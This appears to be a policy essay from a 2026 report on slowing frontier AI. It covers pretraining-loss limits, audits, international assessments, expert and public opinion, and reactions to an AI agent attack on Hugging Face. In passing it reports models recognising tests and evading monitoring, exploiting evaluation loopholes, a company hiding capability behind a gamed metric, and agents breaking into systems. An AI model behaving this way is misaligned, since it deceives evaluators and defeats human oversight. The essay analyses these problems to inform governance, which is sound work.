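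The proposal, which *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length, is an if-then commitment. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specified milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

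In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, students cooperated when they knew exactly where disaster began. A common limit would also give developers an exact line, but one chosen by people. A company that trained a model with a loss of 0.67 would have no particular reason to expect a catastrophe at that point, so other companies or governments would have to penalize it for crossing the limit.

Companies also can't yet compare their models' losses. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone.

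This resembles the mistake about Kazakhstan but should be easier to correct. An evaluator could give both models the same unpublished text and divide each model's total loss by the number of characters. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could create such a test fairly easily. The text would have to be new to both models, because models are unusually good at predicting text they were trained on.

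Comparisons within one company can be uncertain too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and that it admits measuring with only a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

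### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to unreleased models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he supported sharing the data but warned that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. This stage teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

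The table gives some of Kaplan's examples, as Faisal reports them. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

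These examples are strong evidence against a limit based on pretraining loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed one. He had also referred to "other measurements" and identified advances outside pretraining as a problem. The two scientists therefore disagree less than the exchange might suggest, though it is still unclear which other measurements would be good enough.

Kaplan also worried that companies might respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or by spending the waiting period finding better training methods. Lorica (2026) repeats both concerns in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. If a company stored up a year of improvements and then left the agreement, its next model could be a sudden jump in capability.

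Larsen and colleagues accept that this could happen but would still support a limit, because a delay gives safety researchers more time even if progress later catches up, and developers might lift the limit gradually or never. They would prefer one that also restricted the search for better training methods. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on pretraining would come too late.

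A company could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its measured loss on ordinary text would be infinite, and it would seem far from the limit. An auditor would spot this trick, but to catch subtler ones, the auditor might have to read the training code and data, and retrain the model to recover hidden abilities.

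An auditor would also need to know that the company had handed over its best model for testing. No instrument can detect a second model on a private server the way seismometers can detect a large explosion at an undeclared site. Outsiders would have the same difficulty verifying a pause. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November, and rivals would need access to its records to confirm the delay.

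### Measuring what happens inside companies

Anthropic had suggested different measures in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* came out about five days after Amodei called for a slowdown, judging by the date of *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). It proposed three public measurements and gave current figures for Anthropic:

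- how much of the company's AI research and development AI does itself
- how well people can oversee AI agents on the company's systems, and intervene when necessary
- how the company divides its computing power

Competitors might find it hard to agree on how much of their research AI does. If agents write 90% of the code for an experiment that a person chose, AI could have done most of the work or very little of the part that mattered. Computing power is easier to count, but a company still has to decide whether work that makes a model more reliable counts as safety or capabilities. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it made that division, so outsiders mostly have to trust its figures.

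Oversight may be the most useful of the three for an agreement, because it covers both how clever an agent is and whether people could stop it. Kaplan's December proposal also combined a capability score with tests of whether models could evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI was speeding up research. He wanted auditors inside the companies to check the results for models that outsiders can't use.

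Capability scores are also getting less reliable. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that leading models can complete, based on how long the task takes people. It had been doubling about every four months.

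At that rate, models would go from completing eight-hour tasks to completing 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, in roughly 17 months. Testing people on 50 of the longer tasks takes 8,000 hours, compared with 400 for the same number of eight-hour tasks. That is about four years of one person's work, and the models may improve again before the results are ready.

METR's update added longer and more open-ended tasks. People have to judge the quality of a research idea, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies could report real measurements selectively, emphasising these results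 to seem far from a dangerous threshold or coding results to impress investors.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In tests of Claude 4.6, the evaluator Apollo Research found so many signs of this that it could not rely on the results as evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Seismologists measuring underground bomb tests had to correct for the surrounding rock, but they did not have this problem.

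### Three international assessments

Governments that can't measure AI systems themselves can ask scientists to assess the evidence together. There are at least three international efforts to do this.

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 started the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 people write the text. Outside specialists review early drafts. Government nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups then comment on a combined draft, and the writers decide which changes to make. Bengio and colleagues say the government nominees gave only technical feedback and the writers had full discretion over the content. The secretariat includes staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, so the process is not entirely separate from government.

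The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The secretary-general proposed 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. The panel produces an annual summary that should inform policy without prescribing it.

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has the narrower purpose of setting priorities for technical research on AI safety. Singapore's government organised a conference in May 2026, and a steering committee and more than 100 participants from 13 countries commented on several drafts. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and a Chinese state research academy.

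| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the people | The chair leads the writing team; governments nominate advisers | The secretary-general proposes members; the General Assembly appoints them | Organisers invite participants; a steering committee guides the draft |
| What happens when they disagree | Writers describe the disagreement or uncertainty; the chair has final responsibility | Members settle the text among themselves | Writers keep to points of broad agreement and leave out policy |
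| United States | Backed the first edition but not the second | Voted against the appointments | American companies and academics contributed, but the list names nobody from a federal agency |
| China | Nominated an adviser | Voted for the appointments | Companies, academics and a state research academy contributed |
| Other major backers | Britain, the EU, India, Japan and others | 117 states voted for the appointments | Singapore organised it; British, EU, Japanese and Korean officials contributed |

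Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues count 29 national governments backing the *International AI Safety Report*. The second edition names 29 countries that nominated advisers, but not the United States, which Bengio confirmed to *Time* had declined to support that edition. In the February 2026 vote on the UN panel's members, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The government with authority over most of the leading developers has therefore withheld support from the two assessments that governments formally support, though several of those developers reviewed drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*.

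Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but they don't do this for the *International AI Safety Report*. This makes the report faster to produce and harder for a government to weaken, but it also leaves governments freer to ignore it. The report can include disagreements among experts. For example, it describes how economists disagree about future job losses, and it gives four scenarios for AI progress by 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

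The Singapore Consensus avoids many disputes by focusing on which research to do, which is easier to agree on. Researchers at Huawei and OpenAI can agree that somebody should study how models recognise tests, even if they disagree about how dangerous the models are or whether to slow down. Such agreement is useful, but it does not commit a company to changing how it trains models.

The three bodies are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, belongs to the UN panel and sits on Singapore's steering committee. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin sit on the same committee and are senior advisers to the report. The Singapore document also draws its research proposals partly from the report. The two documents could therefore share a mistake because some of the same people worked on both.

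### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the central difficulty for governments as an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and is hard to interpret. Governments may commit to rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

The *International AI Safety Report* has the same problem. Its second edition appeared in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a figure for that length will be only an eighth of the true value a year later. The report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so waiting for more test results will not necessarily produce better evidence.

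The dilemma is less severe for rules that produce evidence. Stephen Casper, who contributed to both the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, argued with two colleagues in 2025 that governments should start with measures such as registering models, requiring outside risk assessments and reporting incidents. If AI turns out to be safer than feared, governments will have imposed some paperwork but learned from it. An unnecessary limit on training would do much more harm, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for one. But if the worst outcome is irreversible, that standard is useful only if it can be met before a disaster.

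### What companies tell each other

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, signed an agreement to exchange safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds:

- vulnerabilities, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data
- threats, such as groups trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities of concern, including those that could help someone develop weapons or attack computers, and those that let a model act on its own

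Companies have good reason to share the first two. A method that bypasses one model's safeguards may work on another's, and an attacker who fails at one company may try the next. A company gives up little by warning its rivals, and may get a useful warning in return. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call such subjects "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

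Capabilities of concern matter more for a slowdown. If Alder tells the other members that its model can attack computers without help, they learn something about both the danger and what Alder believes.

The public doesn't see these exchanges, and the Forum's public description doesn't specify how much detail members must give. The three categories also leave out training methods, pretraining losses, how a company divides its computing power and how fast AI is accelerating its research, so a company could keep all of these private even if it shared every vulnerability it found. No Chinese developer was a party to the 2025 agreement, so the agreement could not give American and Chinese companies a common picture even of the subjects it covers.

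Companies most readily share information that gives them little competitive advantage, but an agreement on the pace of AI development needs information about their main advantages. Pachocki's decision to publish OpenAI's losses and Kaplan's reply are encouraging because both companies released figures that developers normally protect. They did so within two weeks of each other, and no law required it.

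### Opening research to a rival state

*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, goes much further, proposing that the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI and show each other all their AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that, roughly speaking, everyone could see anything an AI researcher could see and run any experiment that researcher could run. Companies would still protect customer data and the models' weights, which even their own researchers could not access directly.

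This would make work like Cotra's at METR easier. For METR's pilot study of four companies in early 2026, her team could ask only questions with an obvious connection to the risk of models pursuing unintended goals. One such question was whether a model reasoned in a form people could not read, and all four companies said theirs did not. But the team could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' replies, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them.

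With open research, scientists could examine the work before deciding what mattered. Governments could write simpler rules, because experts at rival companies would see when someone was following the wording of a rule but defeating its purpose. Developers would also find it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a model that an army or government would later rely on.

Transparency could also make racing less attractive. In the version of the game where racing alone was worth 5 to Alder, Alder raced even if it was certain that Birch would slow. If Birch could see and copy Alder's methods immediately, racing alone might be worth only 2, the same as if both raced. Slowing would be worth 4*p*, so Alder would slow if it thought Birch more likely than not to slow too.

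Cotra accepts that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. A country that was behind could join, learn the leader's methods and leave. The leader could then restart its own programme but could not take the knowledge back. An agreement would therefore need protection against early withdrawal, perhaps opening research in stages or placing both countries' largest computing facilities under joint supervision.

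Open research would also help people outside the agreement. If it revealed a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, a group with a tenth of the computing power used for today's best model could build one as capable. Some of the research would concern attacks on computers or the design of pathogens, and publishing it could be dangerous even if every government behaved well.

Secrecy may protect less than its supporters hope. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability, so dangerous abilities spread fairly quickly despite secrecy. But a delay of a few months could matter a great deal if AI is accelerating research, and it could give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tools.

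Cotra expects that states will probably have to settle for outside auditors, who would see more than the public but less than a company's own researchers. This would be more like 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions without seeing inside the bombs. An auditor could similarly run an agreed text through a model and report the model's loss without revealing how it was trained. Showing that a country had no better model elsewhere would require much wider access to its data centres. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues include hardware that could prove compliance without exposing secrets among their priorities. That hardware is still being researched, so states that wanted an agreement soon would need to let inspectors in.

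## Whether better evidence brings agreement and action on AI

Even if every company and government accepted an auditor's measurements, they might not change their views on AI risk or what they do about it. In the most careful study of whether people change their minds on this, experts spent weeks examining each other's reasons for and against worrying about AI, and their views changed surprisingly little. Companies and governments have sometimes acted despite such disagreement.

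### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were concerned specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The eleven sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

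The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports how sceptics and a concerned group changed their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

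The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

Evidence of danger may not close such a gap. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20%, and would say 30% if a test found the dangerous ability and 10% if it did not. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would say 0.55% after the alarming result and 0.05% after the reassuring one. The alarming result would raise the sceptic's estimate more than fivefold, but it would also widen the gap between the two people from about 20 percentage points to 29. Only the reassuring result would bring them closer. Incidents like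 those of 2026 could therefore make both people more worried about AI and still leave them further apart.

The groups also had different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as people did with large mammals on most continents. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

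The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about how alignment research turned out. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, such as a model harmfully seeking power. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, so a report that persuaded a few respected sceptics might have more influence than its contents alone would give it.

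The researchers chose these people because they disagreed, so the study probably understates how far a less committed person would move. A good forecasting record also doesn't guarantee accuracy about AI. According to The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that models then achieved. But someone can be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that extinction is unlikely.

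### What AI researchers think

AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Alexander reports that in the 2024 edition, over half of 1,580 researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. Researchers may have become more worried between the two surveys, or the results may come from different wordings, since the survey asks about extinction in several ways.

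Researchers may disagree partly because they have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry have more reason to learn them.

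### How the public responds to arguments

An event at Harvard in March 2026 gives some evidence about people who are new to the arguments. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the topic.

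| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate of the risk | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of attendees did not change their answer. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, and they started out far more worried than AI researchers. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Still, the result fits the forecasting study, in which people who knew the arguments well hardly changed their estimates.

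Newcomers may also change their minds because they have not yet heard good counterarguments. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* describes a survey of about 570 people. Those who read arguments for AI risk together with counterarguments lowered their estimates of the risk more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of only 1.3%.

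Warning about extinction is also a poor way to get people to act. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, *AI risk communication for public mobilization* found that messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children did best. But the test came before the incidents of 2026, and people then had fewer real events to connect with the danger.

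The research firm Engagious was running focus groups when the details of the Hugging Face attack came out. Conservative and liberal men and women gave moment-by-moment reactions to a script about AI risk. In late July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August the firm replaced these warnings with a plain account of the attack. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the account made catastrophic risks plausible to both groups, and that most participants had not heard of the attack.

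That is weak evidence that evidence works better than authority, because Engagious used different people in small groups and changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, the August version included an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction.

### Party loyalty and facts

The conservatives' reaction to the executives has two possible explanations. One is identity-protective reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether accepting it would set them against their own group. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this by showing 1,111 Americans a table of numbers. People who were good at maths usually interpreted the numbers correctly when they were about a skin cream, but when the same numbers were about a gun ban, those people did much better if the right answer suited their politics. If people used their skills this way on AI, better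 evidence would not help much.

The other explanation is that the conservatives discounted what the executives said because the executives had a stake in the matter. If so, the conservatives were right to give more weight to the attack, which OpenAI had reason to hide and Hugging Face had confirmed. The August result fits this explanation better, since the script's political implications had not changed.

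Larger studies also suggest that people usually respond to facts. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that strengthened a false belief. The political scientist Alexander Coppock has found that people with opposing views tend to move in the same direction, by similar amounts, when they get the same information. If evidence made both parties ten points more worried about AI, the gap between them would stay the same.

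Before the summer, AI had not divided voters much. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and jobs. They found that people knew little about the subject, that pessimism was widespread and that many wanted the government to act.

### Polls before and after the summer

Shortly before the Hugging Face attack, many Americans thought AI could be catastrophic but did not treat it as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* also found before July that 36% of voters saw AI as a big threat and another 35% found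 it concerning.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by late September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Most people in both parties also thought the government should keep AI under human control. The parties differed more over economic growth, competition with China and the environment. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it.

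These polls asked different questions, so they don't show that the incidents alarmed people. The best comparison comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked the same question in March and September. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the opposite, little changed from March. The question was about daily life, so people could have become much more worried about rogue AI without changing their answer. In the same poll, 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

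### Would a visible incident force agreement?

Many people who work on AI policy have hoped for a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to make governments act but not so serious as to be irreversible. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares public opinion on AI with opinion on abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a personal account by someone who had read about AI risk for years and found Soares and Yudkowsky's book underwhelming, but came to feel that the danger was real after the agents' attack.

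Soares and Yudkowsky's *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody should count on better evidence to bring agreement and action on AI. It gives three main reasons. First, warnings tend to be ambiguous and to get worse gradually, so each new escape attempt by an AI seems like old news. Second, a disaster that people survive would have to involve a fairly weak AI, and companies could then say that the solution is a smarter one. Third, governments respond badly to shocks. They did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though COVID-19 may have come from a laboratory.

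Writing about an earlier chatbot scandal, Gwern argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*). One person sees the start of a takeover where another sees a bug that engineers can easily fix.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions that an incident must meet to lead to effective action, and applies them to pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure. The conditions can also be applied, less formally, to the Hugging Face attack.

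| Condition | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | It happened |
| It comes early enough | Probably, though nobody knows how much time is left |
| It makes a strong impression | On AI developers, yes; most of the focus-group members had not heard of it |
| It is sudden | Yes, but important details took weeks to come out |
| It surprises people | Many, though some had predicted something like it |
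| People blame AI | OpenAI did; some critics blamed poor security |
| It turns people against further AI development | Partly; it also increased demand for better security |
| A good response is ready | Partly; lawmakers had models for reporting rules, but nobody had a way to enforce a slowdown |

### What happened after July 2026

Some of the strongest reactions came from AI developers themselves. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. The summer's events also led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

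Governments reacted less. Regulators used powers they already had, Congress had passed none of its three main AI bills by early December, and the president called the danger a hoax. The European, Californian and New York laws on frontier models all predate the attack.

Soares's prediction therefore looks right about agreement but too pessimistic about action. The world did not respond with the "collective shrug" that he and Yudkowsky described in 2025. But a company that pauses training to repair its security has not accepted their case for halting frontier AI. They had also said that an incident could help if people in government were ready to use it. That fits the regulators, who could act quickly because legislators had given them powers years earlier. Five months is a short time to judge a legislature, since even the Montreal Protocol came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole.

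### A letter that asked for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. It says that companies and countries may need more time, but that competition discourages each from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta on 29 July, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories on 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

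The employees could sign the letter without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was or whether anyone should slow down yet, and they gave different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a deadly race, while an Anthropic employee from outside the United States was thinking of "the liberties of the free world". This fits what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the letter helps to establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. The letter's public list of names establishes that common knowledge better than a private poll of the same people could.

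Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the employee letter calling for a brake on AI, whereas the leading companies had not backed a 2023 letter calling for a pause. Mark Zuckerberg objected to the new letter the same day, saying that talk of AI doom and centralised regulation was itself more dangerous, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it. Other critics suspected that leading companies wanted to change the rules because they were falling behind.

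The letter does not commit anyone to slowing down, which made it easier to sign. It does not mention Hugging Face, and its stated concern is that AI will soon automate AI research. The attack may have led some people to sign without being the reason for the letter.

### Who had to agree

The letter, the company slowdowns and the laws all went ahead while people disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Each needed agreement from fewer people, on a narrower set of facts, than a treaty would.

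| | Who had to agree | On what facts | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The individual employees | AI might speed up its own development beyond human control | It contains no commitment to check |
| Company slowdowns | One company's leaders | Its own models or security needed work | Only with access to its records |
| EU AI Act | The European Parliament and enough member states | The most capable models could cause serious harm across the EU | Partly; the European Commission can demand documents and test models |
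| California and New York laws | One legislature and governor each | Serious incidents are likely enough that officials should hear about them | Outsiders can read what companies must publish but not verify most of it |

The company slowdowns need not contradict the game between Alder and Birch, in which a developer that doubts its rival will slow down should race. OpenAI had a reason to pause whatever its rivals did, because agents that break into other companies and take over internal systems are a direct threat to OpenAI. The United States similarly cut CFCs mainly for its own benefit. But such a slowdown can end as soon as the company thinks it has fixed the problem. Cotra thinks companies should keep slowing down on their own when they need to, but that lasting safety will probably require shared standards that apply to all of them.

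People with very different beliefs about the risk can also support the same cheap precaution. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy $100 trillion, slightly less than the world's annual output, and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. The precaution is worth up to $2 trillion to someone who puts the risk at 20%, and up to $12 billion to the median sceptic in the forecasting study, who put it at 0.12%. Even $12 billion would pay for a great deal of incident reporting and outside testing. The two would still disagree about a long halt to training. Many of the sceptics in that study thought even their own low forecasts were worryingly high.

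Members of the public seem to reason in a similar way. Participants in the first round of Engagious focus groups supported all six policies the firm described, including incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. If these groups are typical, the main obstacle to such policies is more likely to be that few voters care enough about AI to base their vote on it than that people doubt the risks.

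### The costs of waiting and of going first

Waiting for experts to agree could take a very long time. In the forecasting study, answering one of the most useful questions would close only about 5% of the gap between their views by 2030. Requiring consensus before acting also gives opponents of regulation a reason to manufacture doubt, as campaigners against the Kyoto climate treaty did. Soares and Yudkowsky similarly criticize people who want to wait for a clearer alarm, since they can use each warning as an excuse to wait for the next.

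But rules without broad support can disappear quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that December he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State laws are harder to undo than a president's order, but companies may put less effort into complying if they expect a court to strike the laws down.

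Early rules can also aim at the wrong thing. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California and New York adopted. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, written before ChatGPT, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

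These examples support adopting rules that officials can revise more than they support waiting. Lawmakers who waited another year in 2021 would not have learned how agents would behave in 2026, but a reporting rule with an outdated threshold still produces some evidence, and a legislature can change the threshold.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost, and asked a group of academics for advice. Their 2025 report recommended more transparency and incident reporting without settling how dangerous AI is, and he signed SB 53 three months later. Supporters of the first bill can fairly say that the state lost a year and ended up with a weaker law.
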